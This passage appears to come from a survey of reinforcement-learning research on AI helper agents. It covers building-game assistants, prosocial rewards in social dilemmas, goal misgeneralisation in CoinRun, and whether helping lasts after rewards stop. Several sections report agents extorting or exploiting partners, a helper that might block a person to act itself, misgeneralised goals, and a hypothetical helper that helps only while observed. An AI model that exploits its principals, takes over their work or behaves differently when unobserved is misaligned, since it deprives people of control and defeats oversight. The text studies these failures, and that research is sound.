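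Without memory, the helper's share of the house fell from 25% to slightly below zero, meaning it did marginally more harm than good. The network also tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. A penalty for changing its earlier predictions too quickly reduced this, and without the penalty the helper's share was 18%.

### Simulating the person

The helper needs far more practice than people could provide, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people for it to practice with. They also recorded 18 building sessions by five real people, who worked alone in half the sessions and had an experienced player as the helper in the rest. Some of the simulated people learned from reward alone, and some imitated the recordings. Others used piKL, a method that starts from an imitation and searches for actions that also earn a high reward. The table shows one of each kind.

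| Builder | Error in predicting people who build alone | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by reward | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The imitation model predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated over a long session, so it built too slowly. Adding search brought its pace close to that of real people and hardly affected its predictions. The researchers then trained a helper with each simulated person and tested it with all the others. Simulated people made by imitation with search generally produced the best helpers and those trained by reward alone produced the worst, so, as in Overcooked, an ideal player was a poor model of a real partner.

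They also compared the method with two assistants trained in ways that imitate how companies build commercial ones. The first learned to predict a person's next action without seeing the plan, and acted only when confident, much like software that completes a programmer's code. The second started from the first and learned to copy the experienced human helper.

| Helper | Blocks the simulated person placed or broke | Helper's share of the house |
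|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's actions | 240 | 2% |
| Copies a human helper | 241 | 3% |
| *AssistanceZero* | 179 | 26% |

The helper in the third row had only nine recorded sessions of human help to copy, while the *AssistanceZero* helper practised at length with simulated people and learned from the true plans of the training houses. So the comparison doesn't fairly measure what imitation could achieve, but it does show that practice in simulation can make up for a shortage of human examples.

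### Sixteen builders

Sixteen people then tried the helpers. Each person built the same house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with the helper that copied a human, with the *AssistanceZero* helper and with an expert human helper. The order of the four conditions varied between participants, because people get faster each time they rebuild a house. Participants didn't know which helper they had.

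People needed significantly fewer actions with the *AssistanceZero* helper than alone. Breaking a wrong block counts as an action, so this measure includes repairing the helper's mistakes. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the *AssistanceZero* helper's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the helper that copied a human and 4.0 for the human expert.

Participants were particularly impressed by how the helper responded to corrections. In one example, it built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the helper inferred the correct height and removed the others. Such corrections are unusually reliable here because the person has a blueprint and always knows exactly what the house should look like. Someone designing a house as they went along might break a block just to see how the house looked without it.

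### Score, effort and opinion

The experiments with people measure different benefits, and a helper can do well on each measure without being much help in other respects.

| Measure | Used by | A helper could do well by |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the pair | Carroll and colleagues, Tylkin and colleagues | Doing most of the work itself |
| Person's actions saved | *AssistanceZero* | Acting before the person has decided |
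| Person's rating | *AssistanceZero*, Zhang and colleagues | Staying out of the way |

The measures can disagree. In the cross-environment study, people scored higher with one agent but preferred another. A score alone can't reveal such a conflict, and Woodward and colleagues reported only scores from their fruit-collecting trial.

They agreed better in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. People also found its highest-scoring agent less frustrating and less of an obstacle than the others. That agent predicted people's movements better than chance. Its predictions were more accurate in games with higher scores, possibly because skilled players are more predictable or because accurate predictions raised the scores. The researchers could also estimate a person's skill from the agent's memory, and these estimates loosely matched how much experience people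 said they had with the game.

### Losing control

A helper that acts on a guess takes a decision away from the person, even when the guess is right. The score doesn't measure the loss of control that people reported in the assistive-robot study. When people in the ring-shaped kitchen gave up their preferred route to an agent that didn't yield, the score improved because the collisions stopped and cooking resumed.

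Some rewards encourage a helper to take over. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that a helper rewarded only for its own correct blocks might stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself. A shared reward removes this incentive because a correct block counts the same whoever places it. For the same reason, it doesn't encourage the helper to leave any blocks for a person who enjoys building.

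An experiment can vary who makes the decisions while keeping the task the same. In *What Can I Do for You* (2026), 24 people played virtual reality games with an AI companion. In one mode the companion carried out spoken commands, and in another it proposed a strategy and waited for the player to agree. A helper in the building game could show where it intended to put a wall before building it, though this would interrupt the person more often.

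### Losing skill

Help can also deprive a person of practice. In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a coach to improve what people can do without its help. The coach's objective is the return the learner could expect if all help stopped now, whereas an ordinary helper's reward depends on how well the person performs with help.

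The task was to fly a simulated racing drone through a series of gates. The coach combines the learner's command with that of an expert program:

command = λ × expert's command + (1 − λ) × learner's command

At λ = 0 the learner flies unaided, and at λ = 1 the expert takes over. The coach learned to set λ by practising with simulated learners, whose skill could change after each success or failure. Beginners were most likely to improve after a success, while more skilled learners gained more from their mistakes. The coach received a reward whenever the simulated learner's skill rose. It estimated real people's skill from how quickly they passed each gate.

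Thirty-three people each flew two test laps before and after about 40 minutes of training. They trained with this coach, with a program that gradually reduced its help on a fixed schedule, or with a copilot that changed their commands only as much as needed to keep them safe and on course. The table gives the improvement between the two tests.

| Training | Reduction in lap time | Fewer failures per lap |
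|---|---|---|
| Coach | 27.9% | 3.52 |
| Help that fades on a schedule | 11.3% (not significant) | 2.00 |
| Copilot | 6.2% (not significant) | 1.11 (not significant) |

The people who trained with the copilot did not reliably improve. That fits the concern that preventing mistakes also prevents learning, but the evidence is weak. There were only 11 people in each group, and the differences between the coach's group and the other two were not statistically significant. People also controlled only two of the drone's four commands, and the tests came straight after training, so they don't show how long the improvement lasted.

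No group became reliably worse, so the experiment is not evidence that help destroys existing skill. Wang and colleagues had no group practise the 15 laps without help, so the experiment can't show whether the copilot held people back compared with ordinary practice.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) includes this comparison in its design. People who don't consider themselves skilled at a game make a first move before any help is available, which gives a rough measure of their initial ability. Some then finish the puzzle alone, while others can consult an AI assistant. Afterward, they all solve similar puzzles without the assistant. The same design would suit the building game, where researchers could ask people who had built several houses with a helper to build a new one alone, and compare them with people who had never had a helper.

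## Comparison with prosocial agents that have their own interests

Most of the helpers described so far have little or nothing to lose by helping. Researchers have done more work on mixed-motive games, in which every agent has its own reward and can gain by leaving the effort to others. They try to make such agents prosocial, usually by adding a term to each agent's reward that depends on the other agents' rewards. A pure helper is the limiting case in which only that term remains.

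### One stag hunt, three rewards

Two agents each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hunt a stag or catch a hare. If both hunt the stag, each gets 4. An agent that hunts it alone gets 0, and a hare always pays 3. Let p be the probability that the partner hunts the stag. A selfish agent expects 4p from the stag and 3 from the hare, so it should hunt the stag only if p is above 0.75. Changing that one agent's reward changes the calculation:

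| Agent's reward | Expected value of stag | Expected value of hare | Hunts the stag if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 4p | 3 | 0.75 |
| Sum of both | 3 + 5p | 6 − 3p | 0.375 |
| Other-only | 3 + p | 3 − 3p | 0 |

Under other-only reward, the agent's own hare no longer counts. Hunting the stag can raise the partner's payoff from 0 to 4 and never takes a hare away from the partner, so the agent should hunt the stag if there is any chance that the partner will too.

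*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) uses a weighted sum of rewards, with a weight of w on the partner's reward and 1 − w on the agent's own, so selfish agents, prosocial agents and pure helpers differ only in w. For example, suppose each player in a Stag Hunt gets 4 if both hunt the stag, 0 for hunting it alone and 3 for hunting hare. The agent should then hunt the stag if the probability that its partner will do so is above 0.75(1 − w). Social value orientation expresses the same trade-off as an angle φ, with R = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × partner's reward. An agent at 0° is selfish, one at 45° weights both rewards equally, and one at 90° is a pure helper.

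A lower threshold also affects what the partner learns. Suppose each agent starts with a belief about how likely the other is to hunt the stag, does what is best given that belief, and revises it after every round. If the starting beliefs are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, two selfish agents are certain to settle on the stag in 6% of cases and on hares in 56%. In the remaining cases, the outcome depends on who learns faster. If one agent receives the sum, the figures are 16% and 28%. If one agent receives an other-only reward, it keeps hunting the stag until the partner's belief passes 0.75, so the pair always ends up hunting together. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that every two-agent stag hunt has a weight at which one agent's concern for the other is enough to produce this outcome, and in this game that weight is 1.

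They still warn against weights close to 1. Suppose the partner hunts the stag 1% of the time and never learns. The other-only agent still hunts the stag every day, which raises the partner's average reward by 0.04 and lowers its own by 2.96. With a weight of 0.5 or less, an agent gives up some of its own reward only if the pair's total rises. Their experiments therefore used weights of 0 and 0.5 and left out the other-only agent.

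How much this warning matters for a helper depends on whether anyone is worse off without the hares. In a simulation nobody is, but a delivery robot that waits all day for one unreliable customer misses its owner's other deliveries, and an other-only reward does not include that loss unless the designer adds it.

Making only one agent prosocial was also not always enough in the experiments. In a small grid game, a young plant gave 1 point to whoever picked it and a mature plant gave 2 points to both agents. Making one agent prosocial helped the pair learn to wait for the plant to mature. It helped little in a grid version of the stag hunt. The stag chased the nearest agent, which usually met it alone during early exploration, so even a prosocial agent learned to avoid the stag.

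### Exploitation by a selfish partner

An agent has a reason to defect when its partner cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma, but not in a stag hunt. Suppose two agents get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets −1 and the defector gets 2. The next table shows what each choice is worth to an agent under four rewards. The last row uses inequity aversion, which subtracts half the difference between the agents' rewards.

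| Agent's reward | Partner cooperates: cooperate or defect | Partner defects: cooperate or defect | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 1 or 2 | −1 or 0 | Always defect |
| Sum of both | 2 or 1 | 1 or 0 | Always cooperate |
| Other-only | 1 or −1 | 2 or 0 | Always cooperate |
| Inequity-averse | 1 or 0.5 | −2.5 or 0 | Do what the partner does |

Any weight w above one third, or an angle above about 27°, makes the agent cooperate unconditionally. A selfish partner then learns to defect and gets 2 per round, while the prosocial agent loses 1. This exploits an agent that has its own interests, but it is the best possible result for a pure helper, because the leader gets 2 instead of the 1 from mutual cooperation. The pure helper therefore has no incentive to resist exploitation, and whoever bears its losses has to limit them another way.

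The inequity-averse agent is harder to exploit. Its reward turns the dilemma into a kind of stag hunt, in which cooperating pays only if the partner is at least 83% likely to cooperate too. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, give the general formula for N agents, which goes back to the economists Fehr and Schmidt:

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

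Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, each e is a running total of an agent's recent rewards, and the sums run over the other agents. α sets the size of the penalty for being behind another agent, and β sets the size of the penalty for being ahead.

Results depend heavily on these weights. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) found that inequity aversion failed to produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. With their payoffs and β set to 0.05, exploiting a cooperative partner was still worth −0.15, compared with −1 for cooperating, so the result shows little about larger values of β.

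Aversion to earning less than others can also turn agents against each other. In a game where seven agents share apple patches and can fire penalty beams, Mohamed and colleagues found that inequity-averse agents with access to each other's true rewards almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. Their total return averaged −1,935.

Using this formula for a pure helper would be a mistake. A helper that receives no reward of its own has less than the leader whenever the leader succeeds, so the α term would give it an incentive to hold the leader back.

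### Free-riding and unequal work

Many experiments on prosocial agents use a game called Clean Up. Agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat, but apples stop growing when a nearby river gets dirty, and cleaning the river earns nothing. Each agent therefore earns more by eating while another agent cleans.

Wei and colleagues combined concern for the partner with a preference for equal returns:

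u = [α × (own return)^ρ + (1 − α) × (partner's return)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

At ρ = 1, the combined formula is the ordinary weighted sum, and lower values of ρ penalise inequality more. The Clean Up experiments used α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. Suppose an agent can either split a reward of 10 equally with its partner or give the partner all of it. With these settings, both formulas value the equal split at 5. The ordinary sum values the gift at 7, so the agent would give everything away, but the combined formula values the gift at only 1.7.

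They trained pairs of agents ten times with each reward, in a version of the game where half of all cleaning attempts fail.

| What each agent learns from | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Joint reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0 of 10 | 0.12 |
| Shared reward | 0 of 10 | 0.18 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 9 of 10 | 0.31 |

With shared reward, one agent did all the cleaning in every run. The other received the same reward without cleaning, so it had little incentive to learn to clean. In an easier version of the game, both agents cleaned in six of ten runs with the combined method and in three of ten with inequity aversion. Comparing these two methods doesn't isolate the effect of combining the two preferences, because the combined method also uses expected future returns, while the inequity-averse agents compared past rewards.

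Wei and colleagues also varied α, the weight on the agent's own return. As α fell from 0.9 towards 0.1, the pair cleaned more and shared the work more evenly. But when α became extremely small, both the work and the rewards became very unequal, probably because an agent that hardly values its own apples has little incentive to avoid doing all the cleaning.

A single helper that serves one leader can produce the same division of labour. In the foraging game of Woodward and colleagues, the leader largely stopped collecting once the helper had learned what the leader wanted. This is a success if the leader only wants the objects. Two helpers with one leader would have a problem closer to free-riding. Both receive the leader's reward regardless of which one did the work, so a helper can be rewarded without learning to contribute. A penalty for acting gives each helper a further reason to leave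 the work to the other. Better credit assignment can correct the failure to learn, but it can't remove the incentive that the penalty creates.

### Evolving concern for others

The weights in these formulas usually come from a designer's trial and error. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, let a program evolve them instead. Each agent learned from its environmental reward plus an intrinsic reward:

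u = v · ReLU(Wf + b)

The list f contains every player's recent rewards, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights v, W and b define a neural network with two hidden units. Agents learned their policies by ordinary reinforcement learning, while the program copied and slightly changed the more successful reward networks.

The results depended heavily on how the program defined success. It drew five agents at a time from a population of 50 to play Clean Up. When each agent had its own reward network, selected according to that agent's own return, the group did no better than agents without an intrinsic reward, whose total return settled at about zero. When all five players used the same network and selection depended on the group's total return, they did as well as agents with hand-designed inequity aversion. Separate networks also worked if the program put agents that cleaned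 a lot in the same groups.

Concern for others did not survive when the program selected individuals by their own success in randomly mixed groups. Someone who evolves a helper's reward should therefore select by what the leader achieves. Selecting by the helper's own success would favour helpers that stop helping whenever something else benefits them more.

### Paying another agent to help

An agent doesn't need to care about others to help them if they make helping worthwhile. If the coin worth 0.6 is back beside the levers in the corridor example, a selfish helper takes it. But a leader whose apple is worth 1 could offer the helper 0.8 to open the door. The helper would gain 0.2 over taking the coin, and the leader would keep 0.2.

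Yang, Li and colleagues, in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), trained agents to make such offers. A recipient learns from its own environmental reward plus everything other agents give it. The giver has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, which it adjusts to maximise

own environmental return after the recipients have learned − α × incentives given

This method differs from simply adding a "give reward" action because it accounts for what happens after the recipients have learned. A gift changes the recipient's behaviour only after further training, often several episodes later. Giving therefore reduces an ordinary learner's reward immediately, while the benefit arrives too late for the learner to connect the two.

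The method was tested in the Escape Room, where an agent loses 1 point for pulling a lever that lets another agent leave through a door for a reward of 10. With two agents, the best possible total is 9, and the incentive-giving agents came close to it. With three agents, two of which must pull the lever, they came close to the maximum of 8. Ordinary learners earned negative totals. Agents with a "give reward" action sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely between runs.

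The same ability let an agent exploit a simpler partner. In a prisoner's dilemma, Yang, Li and colleagues paired an incentive-giver with an ordinary learner. The giver learned to defect while rewarding its partner for cooperating. Excluding those rewards, the giver earned 0 and the partner −3, whereas mutual cooperation would have given each of them −1.

Altmann and colleagues also found that these learned incentives no longer sustained cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma when all the payoffs were rescaled, even though rescaling leaves the structure of the game unchanged. The incentives failed because their size depended on the original scale. In their method, DRIVE, an agent that has just done at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbour. The neighbour subtracts this figure from its own recent average and returns the difference. The first agent then adds the difference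 to the reward it learns from, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. If one agent repeatedly earns 0 by exploiting a partner that earns −3, the difference is −3, so the exploiter learns from a reward of −3 and the partner from a reward of 0. This swap makes cooperation the better choice whatever positive number the payoffs are multiplied by.

In longer games, three of four patterns of changing rewards hardly affected DRIVE, and the fourth caused brief dips in cooperation. But the method depends on honest reports, and an agent that falsifies its reports can impose unjustified penalties on others.

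If all the leader's rewards become ten times larger, the best policy under an other-only reward stays the same. For a helper that also values a coin, rescaling only one of the two rewards could change the best policy.

### Agents that anticipate each other's learning

Incentive-givers influence a partner by paying it. Learning-aware agents do so through their actions in the game. An early method, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), makes agent i improve

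Jᵢ(φᵢ, φⱼ + Δφⱼ)

where Jᵢ is its expected return, φᵢ and φⱼ are the two agents' policies, and Δφⱼ is the change that agent j is about to make by learning. Agent i therefore chooses a policy partly for what it will teach its partner.

LOLA needs access to the partner's policy. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) removes this requirement by giving the agent a memory that spans many games, so it can observe its partner learning. A partner typically updates its policy after a batch of games played in parallel, so one action can slightly change how the partner plays in all the later games in the batch. The method therefore credits each action with the results of those later games as well as the rest of the current game.

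In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, learning-aware agents learned to extort ordinary learners. An extorting agent makes cooperation more rewarding for its partner than defection, but defects often enough to keep the larger share. When two extorting agents met and continued to train, they became cooperative, because neither would give in to the other. Learning-aware agents also learned to cooperate with each other in groups that included ordinary learners. In groups of only learning-aware agents, they kept defecting against each other, because none of them ever saw how an ordinary learner responds.

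In a two-player version of Clean Up, ordinary learners did more of the cleaning when paired with a learning-aware agent. They still earned more than with partners trained by the older methods, because both agents wasted less time freezing each other. So an agent can be exploited by its partner and still be better off than with a less capable one.

A leader doesn't need to extort a pure helper, which already gives all it can. A helper that has some interests of its own and learns in the ordinary way would be easier to extort. Learning-awareness could also be useful in a helper. The drone coach of Wang, Gu and colleagues similarly chose its actions for their effect on what the learner could do later. But learning-awareness would also make a helper better at manipulating a leader whose goals can change.

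### Judging others' rewards by one's own

Inequity aversion and most other social preferences require an agent to know what the others earned, which is easy to arrange only in a simulation. Mohamed and colleagues replaced this information with a guess. Each agent learns a model f of its own reward from its own experience, then applies it to what it sees another agent do:

estimated reward of j = f(what j observed, what j did, what j observed next)

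An agent that has been rewarded for eating an apple will estimate that another agent is rewarded for eating one too. It can add its estimates of the other agent's rewards to its own reward through a social preference, or use them only to adjust its policy updates.

In an Escape Room with five agents, two versions of the method reached the maximum total of 17, as did agents that saw the true rewards. Ordinary learners never learned to pull the lever. A version based on social value orientation reached about half the maximum, because it gave too little weight to the others' gains.

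In Clean Up with five agents, the estimates also supported a fairer division of work. The most productive group used true rewards and valued the others' gains. It collected 1,530 apples per episode, but its poorest agent got nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. A group that used estimated rewards, inequity aversion and a forecast of future rewards collected about 12% fewer apples, but each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. This version failed when the agents could see only part of the map, because the forecast was then wrong about who was ahead.

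The method is a poor fit for a pure helper, which has no reward of its own from which to learn f. A robot with its own reward would treat people as having the same goals, such as a charged battery. It would still need goal inference to learn that a person wants coffee.

### When an attempt at kindness does harm

Goal inference becomes harder if the leader also cares about other people, or dislikes them. Suppose a cook blocks the stove to annoy a colleague. A helper that has seen only these two together may conclude that the cook enjoys standing at the stove. If it acts on this conclusion, it will help the cook block the stove.

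Villin and Dimitrakakis tested whether observing agents in different groups solves this problem, as their theory predicts. Their best method first estimates the agents' policies from recordings, then looks for personal rewards and altruism levels under which each policy would be nearly the best response to the others. In random games with three players and 512 states, its error in estimating altruism was 0.024 with recordings from several groups and 0.352 with the same amount of play from a single group. Guessing would give an error of 1. Another of their methods had an error of 0.059 with a single group, so the benefit of varied groups depends partly on the method.

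They then simulated a kitchen with three mildly antisocial chefs, two of whom worked at a time. An artificial partner replaced one chef and acted on the inferred rewards at an altruism level the researchers set. With their method, raising that level reliably helped the remaining chef. The error in the chef's return was 0.025 after observing all three pairs and 0.330 after observing one. With an older method that used observations of only one pair, raising the intended altruism did not help the chef and sometimes left the chef worse off.

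This problem is most serious for pure helpers, because they put all their weight on the inferred reward, while agents with their own interests put only part of it there. The experiment also made inference easier, because the chefs knew one another's rewards and had the same attitude towards every colleague.

### One helper, several leaders

A pure helper doesn't compare its own share with anyone else's, but it has to compare leaders if it serves more than one. Suppose two leaders are waiting behind different doors, the helper can open one door per episode, and an apple is worth 1 to the first leader and 0.9 to the second. A helper whose reward is the sum of theirs always opens the first leader's door. After ten episodes, the first leader has a total reward of 10 and the second has nothing.

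The fairness formula of Wei and colleagues works here if the two leaders' returns replace those of the agent and its partner. With equal weights and ρ = 0.2, always serving the first leader scores 0.3, and alternating between the leaders scores 4.7. Alternating reduces the total reward by the value of half an apple but shares the help almost equally. The helper must apply the formula to returns over many episodes, because one leader gets nothing in each episode.

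When a helper has several leaders who value things differently, its designer still has to decide whether fairness means giving them equal amounts or equal returns. Mohamed and colleagues trained groups in which two of five agents valued each apple at 2 instead of 1. Under every preference they tested, those two agents ate about as many apples as the others and so got about twice the return.

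## Whether helping continues when the reward stops

All the helpers and prosocial agents described so far learned to help because training rewarded helping or something that went with it. Whether they keep helping after that reward stops depends mainly on whether they are still learning and what they are learning from.

| Case | What changes for the helper | What theory predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | Its reward stops, and so does its learning | It follows the same rule as before |
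| Reward removed | It goes on learning, but helping earns nothing | It stops helping if helping has a cost |
| New reward | It learns from a reward for something else | It keeps helping only as far as the new reward allows |
| Observation | It can tell when someone is checking | It may help only while someone is checking |

### A frozen policy keeps its rule

In most reinforcement learning, the reward affects an agent only by changing its network's weights. Once training ends, the network turns observations into actions, and the reward is usually not one of the observations, so removing it doesn't change what the agent does. A helper that learned to pull the left lever when the leader steps left will still do so a million episodes later. The helpers that Woodward and colleagues trained helped without seeing any reward during an episode.

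Engineers usually freeze a deployed agent's policy and retrain it only when its performance declines, a practice that Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call "train-then-fix". One exception they describe is Cursor Tab, a program that suggests code. It learns from which suggestions programmers accept, and its developers update it every 1.5 to 2 hours. If the feedback to a helper like this changed, its behaviour could change the same day.

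### Moving right instead of getting the coin

A frozen helper keeps the rule it learned, but that rule may not be "help the leader". In goal misgeneralisation, an agent in a new setting competently pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a video game with procedurally generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but in training the agent could earn just as much by moving right as by seeking the coin.

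This failure can be hard to see from the agent's score. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels even though it did not seek the coin out. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The study's own agent kept learning in the new levels without reward information, and it went back for a coin it had missed. Further learning can sometimes correct a goal even after the reward has stopped.

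Looking inside the agent can also mislead. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent's critic predicted the highest return at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when they made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 cases, which showed that the critic and the policy had learned different wrong goals.

### How a helper could learn the wrong rule

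If the apple is always behind the left door during training, the helper can learn to open that door without watching the leader. The same can happen in any level that never varies.

"Follow the leader" is a subtler mistake, because it does depend on what the leader does. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. During training it often had a partner that visited them in the correct order, and it learned to follow that partner, although its reward depended only on its own visits. When the researchers substituted a partner that took a wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than it would have by moving at random. Its network received its recent rewards as an observation, so it could in principle have reacted to the penalties without any change to its weights,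 but it didn't.

A helper could similarly learn to open whichever door the leader walks towards, which works as long as the leader knows where the apple is. To test for this, an experimenter could show the helper where the apple is and mislead the leader. The helper would open the correct door if it had learned to get the leader to its apple, but the door the leader was heading for if it had learned to go by the leader's direction.

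Other experiments suggest further mistakes. The agents had no leader, so the helper in each row is hypothetical.

| What the agent did | What a helper might do |
|---|---|
| Trained where keys were scarce, it collected every key even when it needed only half of them | Keep bringing the leader keys it can't use |
| Trained in short episodes full of monsters, it went on collecting shields after the monsters had gone | Keep guarding the leader when nothing threatens it |
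| Trained to reach a yellow line, it usually chose a yellow gem over a red line | Help whichever agent has the leader's colour |

More varied training often prevents such mistakes. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably. In the corridor, putting the apple on the right in 2% of episodes would give real helping an average advantage of only 0.02 over always opening the left door. The CoinRun result suggests that an advantage this small can be enough if training is long. But the designer has to know which feature to vary, and Shah and colleagues point out that nobody can anticipate every feature that stays constant in training.

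### Asking a mentor

An agent could also ask for help when it is unsure. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. Their agent had trained with the coin at the right-hand end, and its mentor was another agent trained with randomly placed coins. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next action. They ran each method on 1,000 levels with the coin placed randomly.

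In five versions, the agent asked when its action probabilities showed low confidence. One version, for instance, could ask whenever the most likely action had a lower probability than in 80% of training steps. All five did better than the agent alone, even when requests were rare. But most requests came at the far right wall, after the agent had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in an unfamiliar place.

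A program that looked for unusual observations did better, especially when it used the agent's internal representation of the scene. But asking at random moments worked about as well as this program and clearly better than asking when confidence was low. Random requests probably helped because they brought in the mentor earlier in the level.

To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs to decide when to ask, using the test levels themselves. One received the game's image and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal representation and asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges, where the agent might jump over a coin. The researchers conclude that the agent's network did not represent the coin.

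This is a serious problem for helpers that ask when unsure. If a helper had learned "open the left door", its network might not respond to what the leader does, and the helper would then have no reason to be unsure when the leader turned right. It might ask only after the leader had failed to come through the left door.

### Counting down from 0.9

Now suppose the helper goes on learning after its reward has stopped. Opening the door costs it 0.1 and used to bring a reward of 1, so its learned value is 0.9. Idling is worth 0. Each episode consists of a single choice, and the helper uses Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1. After each unrewarded attempt to help, the update is:

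new value = 0.9 × old value + 0.1 × (−0.1)

The value falls from 0.9 to 0.8, then to 0.71 and 0.629. After n attempts it is

0.9ⁿ − 0.1

The helper's estimated value of helping is 0.009 after 21 attempts and −0.002 after 22, at which point it prefers idling. If the leader needs the door in only one episode out of ten, those 22 attempts take about 220 episodes, so the helper can seem to persist just because it has had few chances to learn that the reward has stopped.

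How long helping continues depends as much on its cost as on the missing reward. With a cost of 0.01 and a starting value of 0.99, the value of helping would fall below that of idling after 44 attempts. With no cost, it would shrink towards zero without reaching it, and the helper would go on helping until idling offered any benefit.

A helper trained by punishment could keep helping much longer. Suppose helping gives a reward of −0.1 and idling gives −1. When the penalty for idling ends, the helper still prefers helping, and it rarely idles, so it is slow to learn that the penalty is gone. It must idle 22 times before it values idling above helping. Without random actions, it would never idle and would keep helping forever. If it picks one of the two actions at random in 5% of episodes, it idles about once in 40 episodes, so the change takes about 880 episodes.

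*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect in single agents. The researchers trained agents with a distorted setting modelled on a mental disorder, then removed the distortion and continued training. Some of the resulting behaviours persisted because they still earned enough reward that the agents never revisited the situations that would have corrected them.

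### Why a policy-gradient learner is slower

A policy-gradient learner adjusts the probability of helping directly, without comparing stored values. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, use a policy with a single adjustable number θ, which can serve as an example:

p = e^θ / (1 + e^θ)

Here p is the probability of helping. The average change per episode is:

change in θ = learning rate × (reward for helping − reward for idling) × p(1 − p)

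The last factor is small when p is close to 1, because a helper that almost always helps rarely gets to compare helping with idling. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a difference in reward of −0.1, the helper takes this long to fall to helping half the time:

| Probability of helping when the reward stops | Episodes until it falls to 50% |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 1,300 |
| 98% | about 5,700 |
| 99.9% | about 101,000 |

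These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 22 attempts above, because the learning rate means something different in each method. At any learning rate, though, a more settled habit lasts longer. Unlearning also takes nine times as long as learning did, because helping was better than idling by 0.9 during training, and idling is now better by only 0.1.

Practical versions subtract the critic's prediction from each return. Just after the reward stops, the critic still predicts almost 0.9, so an act of helping that returns −0.1 is scored at about −1, ten times worse than its actual return. But subtracting a prediction doesn't change the average update, so the outdated prediction makes the decline in helping more erratic but no faster.

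Training methods for language models often compare several answers to the same question. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) describes a version in which an answer's effect on the policy depends on how its reward compares with the others'. If every answer earns zero, there is no difference to learn from, so the behaviour doesn't change.

### What happened when incentives ended

The closest published tests use agents with their own interests. Baumann and colleagues trained pairs of agents in three games while a planning program gave them extra rewards and punishments to make them cooperate. After 4,000 episodes, they switched the planner off and let the agents learn for another 4,000.

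| Game | Gain from defecting against a cooperator | Mutual cooperation with the planner | Mutual cooperation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 0.5 | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | −1 | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Cooperation lasted in the stag hunt because neither agent could gain by abandoning it, but it collapsed in the prisoner's dilemma. Results varied widely between runs in chicken, a game in which an agent gains by defecting only if the other cooperates.

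In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner had almost stopped intervening before anyone switched it off. It first rewarded cooperation, then switched to punishing defection, which required less intervention because the agents rarely defected by then. An observer would have seen two agents cooperating with almost no reward from the planner and might have concluded that they no longer needed it.

*Data sharing games* (2021) reports a similar test with a citizen and a company that holds personal data. A regulator gave both a bonus for cooperating during the first 500 of 1,000 rounds. It also taxed their rewards and divided the proceeds equally. After the bonuses ended, they kept cooperating if the tax remained, but cooperation failed without it. The tax made defection less rewarding. At the highest rate, 50%, an agent that exploited a cooperative partner kept 4.5 of its 6 points, less than the 5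 it would have earned by cooperating.

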